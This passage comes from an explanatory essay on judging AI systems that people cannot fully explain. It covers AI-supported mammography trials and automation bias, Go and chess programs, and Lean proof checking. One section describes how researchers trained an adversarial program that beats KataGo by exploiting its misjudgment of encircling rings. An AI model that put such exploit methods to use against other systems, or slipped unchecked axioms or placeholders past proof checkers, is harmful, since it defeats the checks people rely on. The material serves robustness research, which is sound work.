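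A cancer risk model might pick up the same signal. If one group has more breast cancer at a given age, the signal improves the model's estimates. But if a group has worse access to doctors, its records will show fewer cancers than it has, and the model will learn to give its members scores that are too low. Testing the model on similar records would make those scores look correct. The images could be identical in both cases, so studying them more closely would not show which case applies. Researchers would have to check the model's results separately for each group, against diagnoses that are equally complete for all of them.

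Gichoya and colleagues recommend such audits by race, sex and age. They cite earlier work in which chest X-ray models wrongly classified Black and female patients as healthy more often than other patients, but they did not show that the signal harms patients.

### The MASAI trial

The strongest evidence for AI in breast screening comes from the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI), which enrolled about 106,000 women at four Swedish sites in 2021 and 2022. European programmes normally have two radiologists read every mammogram. In MASAI, a computer randomly assigned each woman either to this standard double reading or to reading with Transpara. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*, describe how the score determined what happened next:

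| Score | Radiologists | Help from the AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | One | Score only |
| 8–9 | One | Score, and marks on suspicious spots |
| 10 | Two | Score, and marks on suspicious spots |
| Highest 1% of scans | Two | As above, with an instruction to recall the woman unless the finding was an obvious false alarm |

Radiologists saw the score from the start but were supposed to turn on the marks only after reading the image themselves. The designers hoped that a low score would make radiologists less likely to recall healthy women and that a high score would make them look harder. They called this intended influence a "beneficial bias". It is in effect a deliberate use of automation bias, which is sensible as long as the scores are good.

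Some of these results come from Hernström and colleagues. The last two rows come from the final analysis by Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (*The Lancet*, January 2026). ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) gives the counts of interval cancers.

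| | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

Radiologists with AI did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers. They recalled 83 more women, and 76 of those recalls led to a cancer diagnosis. They were told to recall women whose scans the software placed in the highest-risk group, but they recalled only 39% of them.

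Interval cancers were the trial's main outcome, because they show what screening missed. The aim was to rule out an increase of more than 20%. The rate with AI was 0.88 times the standard rate, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so the trial narrowly achieved this. It did not show a reduction, because the difference of 11 cancers could easily be chance (p = 0.41), although ecancer reports that AI "reduces" later diagnoses by 12%.

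The extra cancers are also hard to interpret. The AI group had 420 cancers, counting both those found at screening and interval cancers, and the standard group had 355. Random assignment should have given both groups about the same number of tumours, so most of the 65 additional cancers must be ones that would otherwise have been found at a later screening or would never have caused trouble. Screening is meant to find the first kind early, but finding the second kind is overdiagnosis and leads to needless treatment. The share of cancers found at screening does not distinguish between the two. That share would have risen to about 78% even if the AI had prevented no interval cancers, because radiologists found more cancers at screening.

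The types of additional cancer found are fairly reassuring. Most were small invasive tumours that had not spread to the lymph nodes, and radiologists did not find more low-grade cancers confined to the milk ducts, which are the most likely to be harmless. But Sánchez (2026) notes in *Augmentation or erosion?* that the trial measured neither overdiagnosis nor deaths from breast cancer.

### What a trial can justify without an explanation

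Random assignment allows doctors to use a system they cannot explain. The two groups of women differed only by chance, so the way radiologists read the scans probably caused the difference in cancers found. That holds whether Transpara relied on tumours, tissue texture or something nobody has thought of. Tissue samples and the cancer registry showed which women had cancer, so an error in the software could not also corrupt the check on it. Medicine has long accepted drugs on similar evidence before anyone understood how they worked.

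A trial tests a whole procedure, however, and its result may not hold for a different one. MASAI used one country's programme, one make of mammography machine, one AI system and 16 mostly experienced radiologists. An explanation of how the software worked would help people judge which of these details matter. Without one, a hospital with different machines has to test the software on its own patients. Such tests can reveal poor performance. Sánchez describes a model for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, that was already in clinical use when an outside evaluation found an AUC of only 0.63.

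Software updates raise the same difficulty. MASAI used version 1.7 of Transpara. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* found that version 1.7 gave the top score to 87.1% of the cancers that screening had detected, and version 2.1 gave it to 93.5%. The newer version is probably better, but it would send different women to a second radiologist. Researchers can easily test each update on old mammograms with known outcomes. These tests show whether the scores have improved, but not how radiologists will respond to them.

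MASAI also provides little evidence about small groups. Only 113 participants were screened because of a moderate hereditary risk, and radiologists found no cancers among them, with or without AI. Invasive lobular cancers are often hard to see, and radiologists found 31 of them with AI and 40 without it. That difference may well be due to chance, but it is the opposite of the overall result. The trial did not record race, so nobody can use it to check for the kind of shortcut that Gichoya and colleagues warned about.

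In January 2026 MASAI was the only randomised trial of AI-supported mammography with results, according to AuntMinnie's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload*. ScienceBlog reports that others were under way in Norway, Australia and the United Kingdom. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* studies the use of AI in routine practice in Germany. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, cites non-randomised studies in which detection rose by 17% and 18%. MASAI also found higher detection, but in the non-randomised studies the women or clinics with AI may have differed from those without it. Many Swedish regions have already started using AI-supported screening, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

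### What readers do when the AI is wrong

A trial's overall result can conceal cases in which the software led a radiologist astray. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), looked for them by giving 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI system. The radiologists rated each image on BI-RADS, the standard scale of how suspicious a mammogram looks. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong. This is how often each group gave the correct rating:

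| Radiologists | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made almost no difference to radiologists' accuracy when the AI's suggestion was right, but a large difference when it was wrong. Even the most experienced radiologists got fewer than half of the misleading cases right. Diagnostic Imaging reports as an important limitation that nobody read the mammograms without AI. The 12 misleading cases might have been harder than the others, so wrong advice may not account for the whole drop.

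AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports on a July 2026 study that did include unaided reading. Yan Chen and colleagues had ten readers interpret 60 cases alone and again six weeks later with a commercial AI tool. On the cancers the tool failed to mark, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39%. Eye-tracking showed that they also fixed their gaze on these images slightly less often. The radiologists made the same errors of omission as Skitka's students in the flight simulator.

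False alarms did not have this effect. Readers correctly cleared 39% of the healthy women whose scans the tool had marked, compared with 21% when they read alone, possibly because the tool showed a suspicion score with each mark and a score of 10% may have reassured them. Readers can also inspect a mark and dismiss it, but they have nothing to inspect when there is no mark. Applying the 39% sensitivity directly to real screening would be a mistake, because the tool missed 14 of the 40 cancers in this test set and the sample of readers was small.

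Pathologists, who examine tissue under a microscope, can be swayed in the same way. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate. An estimate counted as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the minimum percentage of tumour cells needed for a common genetic test. In 7% of the judgments with AI, an expert who had been right alone switched to a wrong answer after seeing a wrong estimate from the AI. Time pressure did not make these switches more common, but it made the resulting estimates worse. More experienced and more self-assured experts relied on the AI less.

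Overall, estimates were still more accurate with AI. The 7% may also include switches that the AI did not cause, since people who estimate the same image twice often give different answers. The AI also made substantial errors on about half the images, so the experts had many more chances to go wrong than they would with a better system.

In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), eight pathologists diagnosed cases with and without an AI that was more accurate than they were. The AI was wrong in about 120 of 5,264 observations. The pathologists agreed with its wrong diagnosis in 93 of those, but in 81 of those 93 they had already been wrong alone. They abandoned a correct diagnosis in only 12, while 477 wrong diagnoses became correct across the whole trial. The 12 were so few because the AI was rarely wrong where the pathologists had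 been right alone. When it was, they gave up the right answer at least 30% of the time, so they were not especially resistant to bad advice.

Advice that people cannot check may influence them more. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, doctors in specialist training were shown AI risk estimates as they judged breast scans. In 19.4% of cases where the estimate was wrong but they had classified the scan correctly, they changed their plan for the patient to fit the estimate. They could check the classification against the image, but not the risk percentage.

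### When radiologists give good predictions too little weight

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) report an experiment, first published in 2023, that found what looks like the opposite problem. In it, 227 radiologists estimated the probability of various diseases from chest X-rays, sometimes with the AI's probabilities, the patient's clinical history or both. The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, yet seeing its predictions did not improve their accuracy on average. Seeing the clinical history, which the AI did not have, did improve it. The radiologists could therefore use information the AI lacked, but they combined it badly with the AI's predictions.

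Agarwal and colleagues found that radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight compared with their own judgment, and treated the two as independent evidence even though both came largely from the same image.

An invented example shows why the independence mistake matters. Suppose 10% of patients have a disease, which is odds of 1 to 9, and a faint shadow on the X-ray multiplies the odds by 6. A radiologist who notices it should estimate odds of 6 to 9, or 40%. The AI then gives a high probability because of the same shadow. If the radiologist counts this as separate evidence and multiplies by 6 again, the odds become 36 to 9, or 80%, although the patient's risk is still 40%. Double counting can therefore make radiologists worse. Giving the AI too little weight wastes some of its value, but Agarwal and colleagues show mathematically that this mistake alone could not make them worse.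 In the experiment, the AI's predictions helped when it was very confident and did harm when it was unsure.

These results are compatible with the studies of automation bias. Anyone who gives advice any weight will do worse when the advice is wrong, even if that weight is right on average. Dratsch and colleagues looked at cases where the AI's suggestion was wrong, while Agarwal and colleagues looked at all cases together. A count of the errors an AI induced therefore does not show by itself that doctors trust it too much, because the number of errors it prevented matters just as much.

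The chest X-ray study's ground truth is imperfect. Most of the diseases have no definitive test, so the researchers scored everyone against the combined opinion of five specialists. The study also used a 2019 algorithm, but its main recommendation follows from the radiologists' mistakes rather than the algorithm's quality. Unless training can correct those mistakes, the researchers recommend sending most cases to either a radiologist alone or the AI alone, and few to a radiologist with AI.

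MASAI does not contradict this, because no group of scans in the trial went to the AI alone. Radiologists with AI clearly did well, but they were compared with two radiologists, so the trial cannot show whether the remaining radiologist added to the AI's accuracy or reduced it.

### Whether doctors lose skill

Working with AI might also change how well doctors perform without it. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied this at four Polish centres where doctors use a camera to look for adenomas, bowel growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021 the centres introduced software that marks possible growths on the screen, and switched it on or off depending on the date.

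The researchers looked only at examinations done without AI. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients in the three months before AI was introduced, and in 22.4% of 648 patients in the three months after. This drop of 6 percentage points is close to the 8 points that AI adds when in use, according to a meta-analysis that Budzyń and colleagues cite. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they had 28 years of experience on average.

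This is a before-and-after comparison with no group of doctors who never used AI, so anything else that changed that winter could have caused the drop. The later patients were slightly younger, which would lower the rate, and more of them were men, which would raise it, but the drop remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, told Science Media Centre Spain (2025) that the total number of colonoscopies, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors may have looked less carefully. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, found per examination did not change.

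Three months also seems a short time to lose a skill practised for decades. The doctors may have kept the skill but got used to waiting for the software's marks. In a letter under the same title, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that doctors who use AI move their attention to other parts of the job, such as exposing the whole bowel wall, and call this "skill reallocation". They consider it harmful only if hospitals let unaided skill decline too far, and recommend regular practice with the AI switched off. This is plausible, but the study did not measure whether any other part of the examination improved. Budzyń and colleagues replied that they meant their study to generate hypotheses, and called for proper trials.

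Their reply also raises the possibility that finished trials may have overstated the benefit of AI. If the same doctors work both with and without AI, and using it makes their unaided work worse, the group without AI will do worse and the benefit of AI will look too large. MASAI's radiologists rolled dice before each session to decide which group's scans to read, so they also alternated between reading with and without AI. Nothing in the results suggests that their unaided reading got worse, but the trial's design cannot rule it out.

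### Letting AI clear low-risk scans alone

If a radiologist adds little to the AI on the easiest scans, a programme could let the software clear those scans alone. Medical AI researchers Eric Topol and Pranav Rajpurkar have called for a similar "division of labor", according to Radiology Business' *Noted scientists urge imaging groups to consider ‘division of labor’*. Ridley, in *AI software can cut screening mammography workload*, describes an older Swedish simulation, using mammograms from over 7,000 women, in which AI could have spared radiologists from reading more than half of the scans.

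Suppose 100,000 women attend screening and double reading would find cancer in 500 of them, about the rate in MASAI's standard group. If Transpara version 2.1 gives 93.5% of those cancers the top score, about 33 are among the roughly 90,000 scans with lower scores, or one in about 2,700. A single radiologist who read all 90,000, with a 60% chance of finding each of these cancers and a 1% chance of wrongly recalling each healthy woman, would detect about 20 cancers and raise about 900 false alarms. On these rough figures, the radiologist's reading is worthwhile by the override condition if missing a cancer is more than 45 times as bad as recalling a healthy woman.

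Many people would say it is, since a recall usually means a few anxious weeks and a missed cancer can be fatal. But the reading takes time that radiologists could spend on high-scoring scans or on patients waiting for a diagnosis. The 60% may also be too high. Chen's readers found far fewer cancers when the AI had marked nothing, and nearly all low-scoring scans would reach the radiologist with similar reassurance from the AI. The case for automatic clearing is stronger for scores of 1 to 7, where cancers are presumably rarer still, than for all scores below 10.

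A screening programme can also have two radiologists read each scan without seeing the AI's result. This avoids automation bias in the first reading but saves no work. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes a Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, that took this approach. If the AI's score was high enough, the scan went to a joint discussion even when neither radiologist had found it suspicious.

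The MASAI researchers do not think their results support replacing radiologists, since at least one radiologist read every scan. In other fields, AI has been tested without this check. Sánchez describes a trial in which an AI system screened 900 people with diabetes for eye disease without a specialist checking its results. It caught 87.2% of cases and correctly cleared 90.7% of people without the disease, which met the targets agreed with the FDA. But eye disease that needs treatment is much more common among people with diabetes than cancer is among low-scoring mammograms, so 900 people were enough to test the system.

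Supervising automatic clearing would be difficult for the same reason. If radiologists checked a random 5% of the 90,000 cleared scans, they would see one or two cancers in 4,500 scans, too few to reveal that the software had got worse. The programme would have to wait about two years for interval cancers to reach the registry. A sudden change in how many scans receive each score would be an earlier warning, at least of a faulty machine or a bad update. A randomised trial could compare one radiologist with none on low-scoring scans, but the expected difference is so small that the trial would probably need several hundred thousand women in each group.

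## Go and chess programs stronger than any human

Few AI systems have longer or clearer records than Go and chess programs, because a game has an undisputed result within hours and a program can play millions of games. A screening programme, by comparison, may wait two years to learn that its software missed a cancer. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, and each tries to enclose more of the board. In March 2016 Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, then one of the world's best players, by four games to one. Its successor AlphaZero learned chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) without studying any human games. Players now train with such programs and often have to decide how to judge a recommendation they don't understand.

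### How the programs choose a move

According to Google DeepMind, AlphaGo combines two neural networks with a search algorithm. The policy network proposes moves, and the value network predicts the winner from each position. AlphaGo learned first from thousands of expert games and then from games against different versions of itself. AlphaZero uses one network for both tasks and learns only from games against itself.

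The search runs in many short passes. Each pass starts from the current position and follows promising moves until it reaches a position the program has not yet evaluated. The network estimates the chance of winning from there, and the program adds that estimate to the average for every move along the way. At each step, AlphaZero follows the move *a* with the highest value of

*Q*(*a*) + *c* × *P*(*a*) × √*N* / (1 + *N*(*a*)).

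Here *Q*(*a*) is the average chance of winning found so far after the move, and *P*(*a*) is the probability the network assigned to the move before any search. *N*(*a*) is the number of passes that have tried the move, *N* is the number of all passes through the position, and *c* sets how much the search explores. After the last pass, the program plays the move it tried most often.

The search can override the network's initial ranking of moves, as an example with invented numbers shows. Let *c* be 2 and *N* be 10,000. The favourite move has a *P* of 0.5, an average of 0.52 and 9,000 passes, so it scores about 0.53. An odd-looking move has a *P* of 0.02, an average of 0.45 and nine passes. It scores 0.45 + 0.40 = 0.85, so the next pass tries it. After 99 passes, its bonus has shrunk to 0.04. The search mostly abandons the move if its average is still 0.45, but if the average has risen to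 0.55, the search keeps returning to it and the program may play it.

### Move 37

In the second game against Lee, AlphaGo's 37th move put a stone on the fifth line from the edge, higher than usual for that kind of move. Dean (2026) recounts in *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later* that commentators almost unanimously said no human would play it, and that Lee took more than 12 minutes to reply. Fan Hui, a professional who had lost 5–0 to AlphaGo, said the move went "against all conventional teaching", according to Google Arts & Culture. Lee, who went on to lose the game, said the move changed his mind about AlphaGo, which he had thought of as a machine that calculated probabilities.

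DeepMind's engineers estimated a one in 10,000 chance that a human would have played move 37. This figure measures only how unusual the move was, though people often quote it as a sign of brilliance. Many terrible moves would be just as rare. In a statement reproduced by History of Information, DeepMind gave the same figure for Lee's 78th move in the fourth game, which led to his only win. A supervisor who vetoed every move that looked wrong to an expert would have stopped many mistakes by a weaker program, but would also have stopped move 37.

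### Why the reasons are hard to read

Engineers could inspect everything that went into move 37, although the networks' weights are as hard to interpret as any neural network's. The search record is easier to read because it lists sequences of moves, with a visit count and an average value for each. But every sequence ends in a position that the network evaluated, and the record doesn't include the reasons for its evaluation.

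*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the mathematical reason for a move from the conceptual one. The mathematical reason is always that the chosen line had the highest estimated value at each step. The conceptual reason might be that the line makes a player's pieces more active or avoids losing a piece, and many conceptual explanations can fit the same estimated values.

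*Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) found many human chess concepts in AlphaZero's network, although it was trained without human games. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) tested another network, which plays at grandmaster level, for concepts such as control of the centre. The test detected them with up to 85% accuracy in the network's early layers but only 50–65% in its deeper ones, which contribute more to its strength. The deeper layers may rely on concepts that humans lack, or they may hold familiar ones in a form the test did not detect. Researchers are trying similar methods on the internal activity of language models.

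### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

Schut and colleagues tried to find concepts that AlphaZero used and humans did not, and then to teach those concepts to people. They assumed that a concept corresponds to a direction in the network's internal activity, which they represented as a list of numbers, *v*. They began with chess positions in which two late versions of AlphaZero, one slightly stronger than the other, chose different moves. In each position they compared the line of moves AlphaZero chose with worse lines from the same search. They looked for a *v* with as few non-zero entries as possible on which the chosen line scored higher than the worse ones at every step.

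Most of the results were useless or already known, so the researchers applied two filters. The first tested whether a concept was teachable. They took an early version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final one on fewer than 20% of the positions illustrating the concept, trained it on some of those positions and tested it on the rest. This filter removed 97.6% of the concepts. The second tested for novelty by checking whether patterns from AlphaZero's games could reproduce *v* better than patterns from grandmasters' games. It removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts. "New" therefore means rare or absent in a sample of human games, and a human may still have had the idea before.

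Four grandmasters then tried to learn what remained. The earlier preprint, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues' *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), names them as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each solved a set of puzzles on three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then solved new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were. The published results are anonymous:

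| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after | Change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |

(Schut and colleagues give the last change as 6%, which is one extra puzzle out of 16.)

In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square near the centre. AlphaZero moved the bishop two squares further along the same diagonal, which provoked a pawn move, and then brought it back to the square the grandmaster had chosen. A few moves later it gave up its queen for a knight and a bishop, normally a bad trade. The trade leaves White better off because the pawn has moved, whereas White would be losing if the pawn were still on its original square. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of four puzzles before the lesson and two of four after it.

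All four players improved, but the sample is tiny. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept, and Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12. But if each concept counts as one observation, the standard error is at least 0.3, because the changes varied so much between concepts. Although the gain would still be larger than chance usually produces, the evidence is weaker than the published figure suggests. The study also had no comparison group that solved both sets of puzzles without the lesson. The second set may have been easier, or the players may have learned to look for strange moves, as the researchers acknowledge.

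The study also counted a solution as correct only if it matched AlphaZero's, so it measured whether grandmasters came to agree with the program more often. That is reasonable when the program is so much stronger, but a player who learned one of AlphaZero's mistakes would have scored a point for it. The players learned from examples and received no explanation they could pass on. The researchers themselves found it hard to say what the examples of a concept had in common.

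### How human Go changed after 2016

Many more people have learned from Go programs without anyone extracting concepts. *Computers and chess masters* (Bilalić, Graf and Vaci, 2024) summarises several studies of professional games. Move quality was roughly constant until early 2017, when a strong program became freely available. Move quality then rose by about two percentage points in less than two years, and by more among younger players. Players doing military service in South Korea had no access to the program and did not improve significantly, while their peers did. This makes it fairly likely that the program caused the improvement.

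The claim that play became more varied needs qualification. The studies that Bilalić and colleagues review found that new moves became more common and tended to accompany better decisions. In *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, Beheim (2025) examined 118,348 games between humans from 1600 to 2024. The variety of the first two moves had fallen to its lowest point in 2012 and rose moderately once superhuman programs arrived. A burst of change in 2018 was small by historical standards and soon faded. No new family of openings appeared, and players seem to have found new moves mostly within openings they already knew.

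Human moves have matched a program's choices much more often since 2017, according to *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission*. *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (2026) finds that professionals now keep more parts of the board in play at once, as programs do. Lee Sedol said in July 2026 that AI had widened the gap between players because the top ones use it best, according to 서울신문's *‘알파고 대국’ 10주년 맞은 이세돌* (2026).

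The studies of move quality use a Go program to score human moves, so part of the improvement they measure is closer agreement with programs. This matters little as long as the programs are right, but players who have learned to judge positions from programs may be less likely to notice when a program is wrong.

### A weak opponent that beats a superhuman program

Strength in Go is usually expressed as an Elo rating, and the difference between two players' ratings predicts their results. Beheim notes that no human has passed 3,900, while AlphaGo Zero, a version trained without human games, reached 5,185. With that difference, even the best human would be expected to win only about one game in 1,600, so a supervisor has very strong evidence that the program plays better.

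Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an adversary program to beat KataGo, the strongest Go program freely available at the time. The adversary played against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. It used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, but had no access to the network's weights. An early adversary won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search by getting it to pass, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules. Because these wins might have depended on a technicality in the rules, the researchers blocked the tactic and trained again.

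The new adversary won by capturing stones. In Go, a player captures a connected group by filling every empty point next to it. The adversary leaves a small group of its own stones for KataGo to surround with a closed ring, then surrounds that ring from outside. KataGo's network rates the ring as safe until it can no longer be saved. The adversary won more than 97% of games against KataGo at a superhuman setting, using less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

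Yet the adversary plays Go badly. Human amateurs beat the adversary, the adversary beats KataGo, and KataGo beats everyone else. Elo ratings cannot represent this cycle because they give each player a single number.

More search helped surprisingly little. KataGo still lost 72% of games when it searched ten million positions per move, about 2,400 times as many as it needed to be clearly superhuman. This is probably because the search uses the same network to evaluate the positions it reaches. If the network misjudges the ring in nearly all of them, averaging more of its estimates does not remove the error.

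Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers and an amateur player, learned the strategy from the adversary's games and used it to beat KataGo and other leading programs without a computer's help. The adversary needed many practice games against KataGo to find the strategy, but it also worked against programs the adversary had never played. Restricting access to a program is therefore only a partial defence.

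### Attempts at repair

KataGo's developer began adding ring positions to its training in December 2022, and the retrained program defended well against the original adversary. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then tested this repair and two of their own. One put KataGo through nine rounds in which an adversary learned to attack it and KataGo learned to defend itself. The other replaced KataGo's type of network, which builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. For each repaired program they trained a new adversary:

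| Repair | Games won by the new adversary |
|---|---|
| Training on ring positions (KataGo of May 2024) | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 78% |

The programs searched 65,536 positions per move in all these games. With that much search, the vision transformer played at about the level of the best humans, and the other two programs played well above that level.

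The repairs made new attacks harder to develop, and defending against a known attack took little effort. One adversary won 81% of games against the program from the nine rounds, and only 4% when that program searched eight times as many positions. But almost every reliable new attack was another version of the ring. The versions differed in the shape of the ring or of the stones inside it, and a human would find them all about equally easy to handle. The programs had learned to handle particular rings without learning what makes any ring vulnerable.

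Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause. A program that plays only against itself never faces an opponent that would try such a strategy, so it can keep misjudging the ring for millions of games without losing because of it. They suggest training against a wider range of opponents.

The newest version of KataGo tested against the attack dates from May 2024. Later versions may resist it better, but showing that would require newly trained adversaries, since every repair so far has looked good against old ones. Ordinary matches do not settle this. *이세돌 이후 10년… 신진서도 넘지 못한 AI의 벽* (이, 2026) reports that in July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, resigned after 245 moves in the first game of a three-game match against KataGo. PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* reports that a human won a series. Neither result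 is evidence about the ring weakness unless the human was trying to form a ring, and a handicap would make a human win weaker evidence still.

### Which positions a winning record covers

A program's record averages its results over the positions its opponents happened to bring about. Suppose a dangerous ring arises in one ordinary game in 100,000, and the program loses 90% of those games. A million ordinary games would include about nine such losses, too few for anyone to notice a pattern. An opponent who can bring about a ring in every game would win 90% of the time. The 3/*n* rule fails here because it assumes that future cases resemble past ones, and an opponent looking for a weakness will seek out positions unlike those in the record.

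KataGo's record was good evidence of how it would perform against people trying to play well, but almost no evidence of how it would perform in positions such people never reach, however many games the record contained. This gap matters more when an adversary can choose the cases a system faces. An enemy air force, for example, can study how a missile battery classifies aircraft and fly in ways that exploit its errors. Tumours do not adapt to the software that reads mammograms, so results on ordinary mammograms remain informative until the patients or the machines change.

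Tseng and colleagues argue that other AI systems will be harder to secure than Go programs, which are far stronger than humans, face only legal moves, and train against an opponent from the start. They also point out that image classifiers and language models fail badly on inputs designed to mislead them. Those systems train on more varied data than self-play provides, so variety alone has not been enough to prevent gaps like the one in Go programs.

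A much weaker supervisor could also help against the ring. An amateur who overrode KataGo whenever its moves looked odd would ruin its play, but the same amateur could learn in a short lesson to recognise a threatened ring, and could step in only then. The supervisor would still have to know what to watch for, and people had little reason to suspect this weakness from KataGo's ordinary games.

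## Machine-written proofs checked by machine

AI systems now write proofs far too long for anyone to read, and mathematicians accept many of them because another program has checked every step. People can trust the checking program because it is fairly simple and its result does not depend on who wrote the proof. A proof covers every case its statement describes, including the ones an opponent would pick, whereas a Go program's record covers only the kinds of position it has met, so an opponent can beat it by steering toward other positions.

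### How a small program checks a long proof

A formal proof is one checked all the way down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic (Hales, 2026, *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*). This takes too many steps to do by hand, so mathematicians use programs called proof assistants. The most popular is Lean, whose shared library, Mathlib, contains nearly 300,000 theorems.

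Lean stores each proof as a formal object that anyone can recheck. If *f* is a proof that every number divisible by 4 is even, and *h* is a proof that 12 is divisible by 4, then applying *f* to 12 and *h* produces *f* 12 *h*, a proof that 12 is even. A part of Lean called the kernel checks this proof by confirming that *f* takes a number and a proof that the number is divisible by 4, that 12 and *h* match those inputs, and that the result is a proof of the stated theorem. A long proof consists of millions of such steps, and the kernel checks them all by the same few rules. *Lean* (Freer and Subramanian, 2026) describes this design as a small trusted kernel that checks untrusted proofs.

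Machine checking suits models that are often wrong. Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that a language model can make up nonsense without doing harm, because the checker rejects the invalid proof and the model has to try again. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that in October 2026 OpenAI released solutions, some of them partial, to 372 of about 4,000 open problems it had given a model. A system that fails on nine problems in ten would be of little use if nobody could tell which answers were right, but a checker can pick out the valid proofs.

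Proof assistants have also settled doubts about older computer proofs, such as Appel and Haken's proof of the four-colour theorem. In 2005, Georges Gonthier formalised that theorem in about 60,000 lines for the proof assistant Rocq, according to *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026).

A reader who accepts a machine-checked proof without following it doesn't have to trust its author, but does have to trust the kernel, the axioms and the formal statement. The kernel can have bugs. Lean's had one in 2026 that could have let it accept a proof of a false statement. Checking the proof with a second kernel, written by different programmers, reduces this risk because a bad proof would have to get past both.

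Axioms are assumptions accepted without proof, so an author could "prove" anything by adding it as an axiom. An author can also fill a gap in a proof with a placeholder called *sorry*. Lean can list every axiom a theorem depends on, and *Introduction to Lean*, a university lecture, notes that the list also shows any use of this placeholder. Comparator, a tool in Lean's package registry, automates the check. A person writes a file that states the theorem without a proof, the machine supplies a second file with the proof, and Comparator checks that the second file proves the same theorem using only permitted axioms.

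Checking a proof by machine can take a lot of computing power. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that its AI system Claude had formalised Fermat's Last Theorem in 13 million lines of Lean. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard writes in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), on his Xena blog, that his own machine ran out of memory when he tried to check it, so Anthropic lent him one with 96 processor cores. Most people who accept this proof therefore also trust Buzzard, or someone else with a powerful enough computer, to have run the check honestly.

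### Two conjectures settled in late 2026

An OpenAI model proved the local smoothing conjecture on 18 October 2026, and the proof was formalized in Lean the next day, according to *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题* (杨, 2026). Christopher Sogge conjectured in 1991, roughly, that waves can focus very sharply only for a short time, so they are usually much less concentrated than at their sharpest focus. Human mathematicians had proved this in two dimensions in 2019, and the new proof covers every dimension. It also settles the Kakeya conjecture, which is about how little room it takes to turn a needle.

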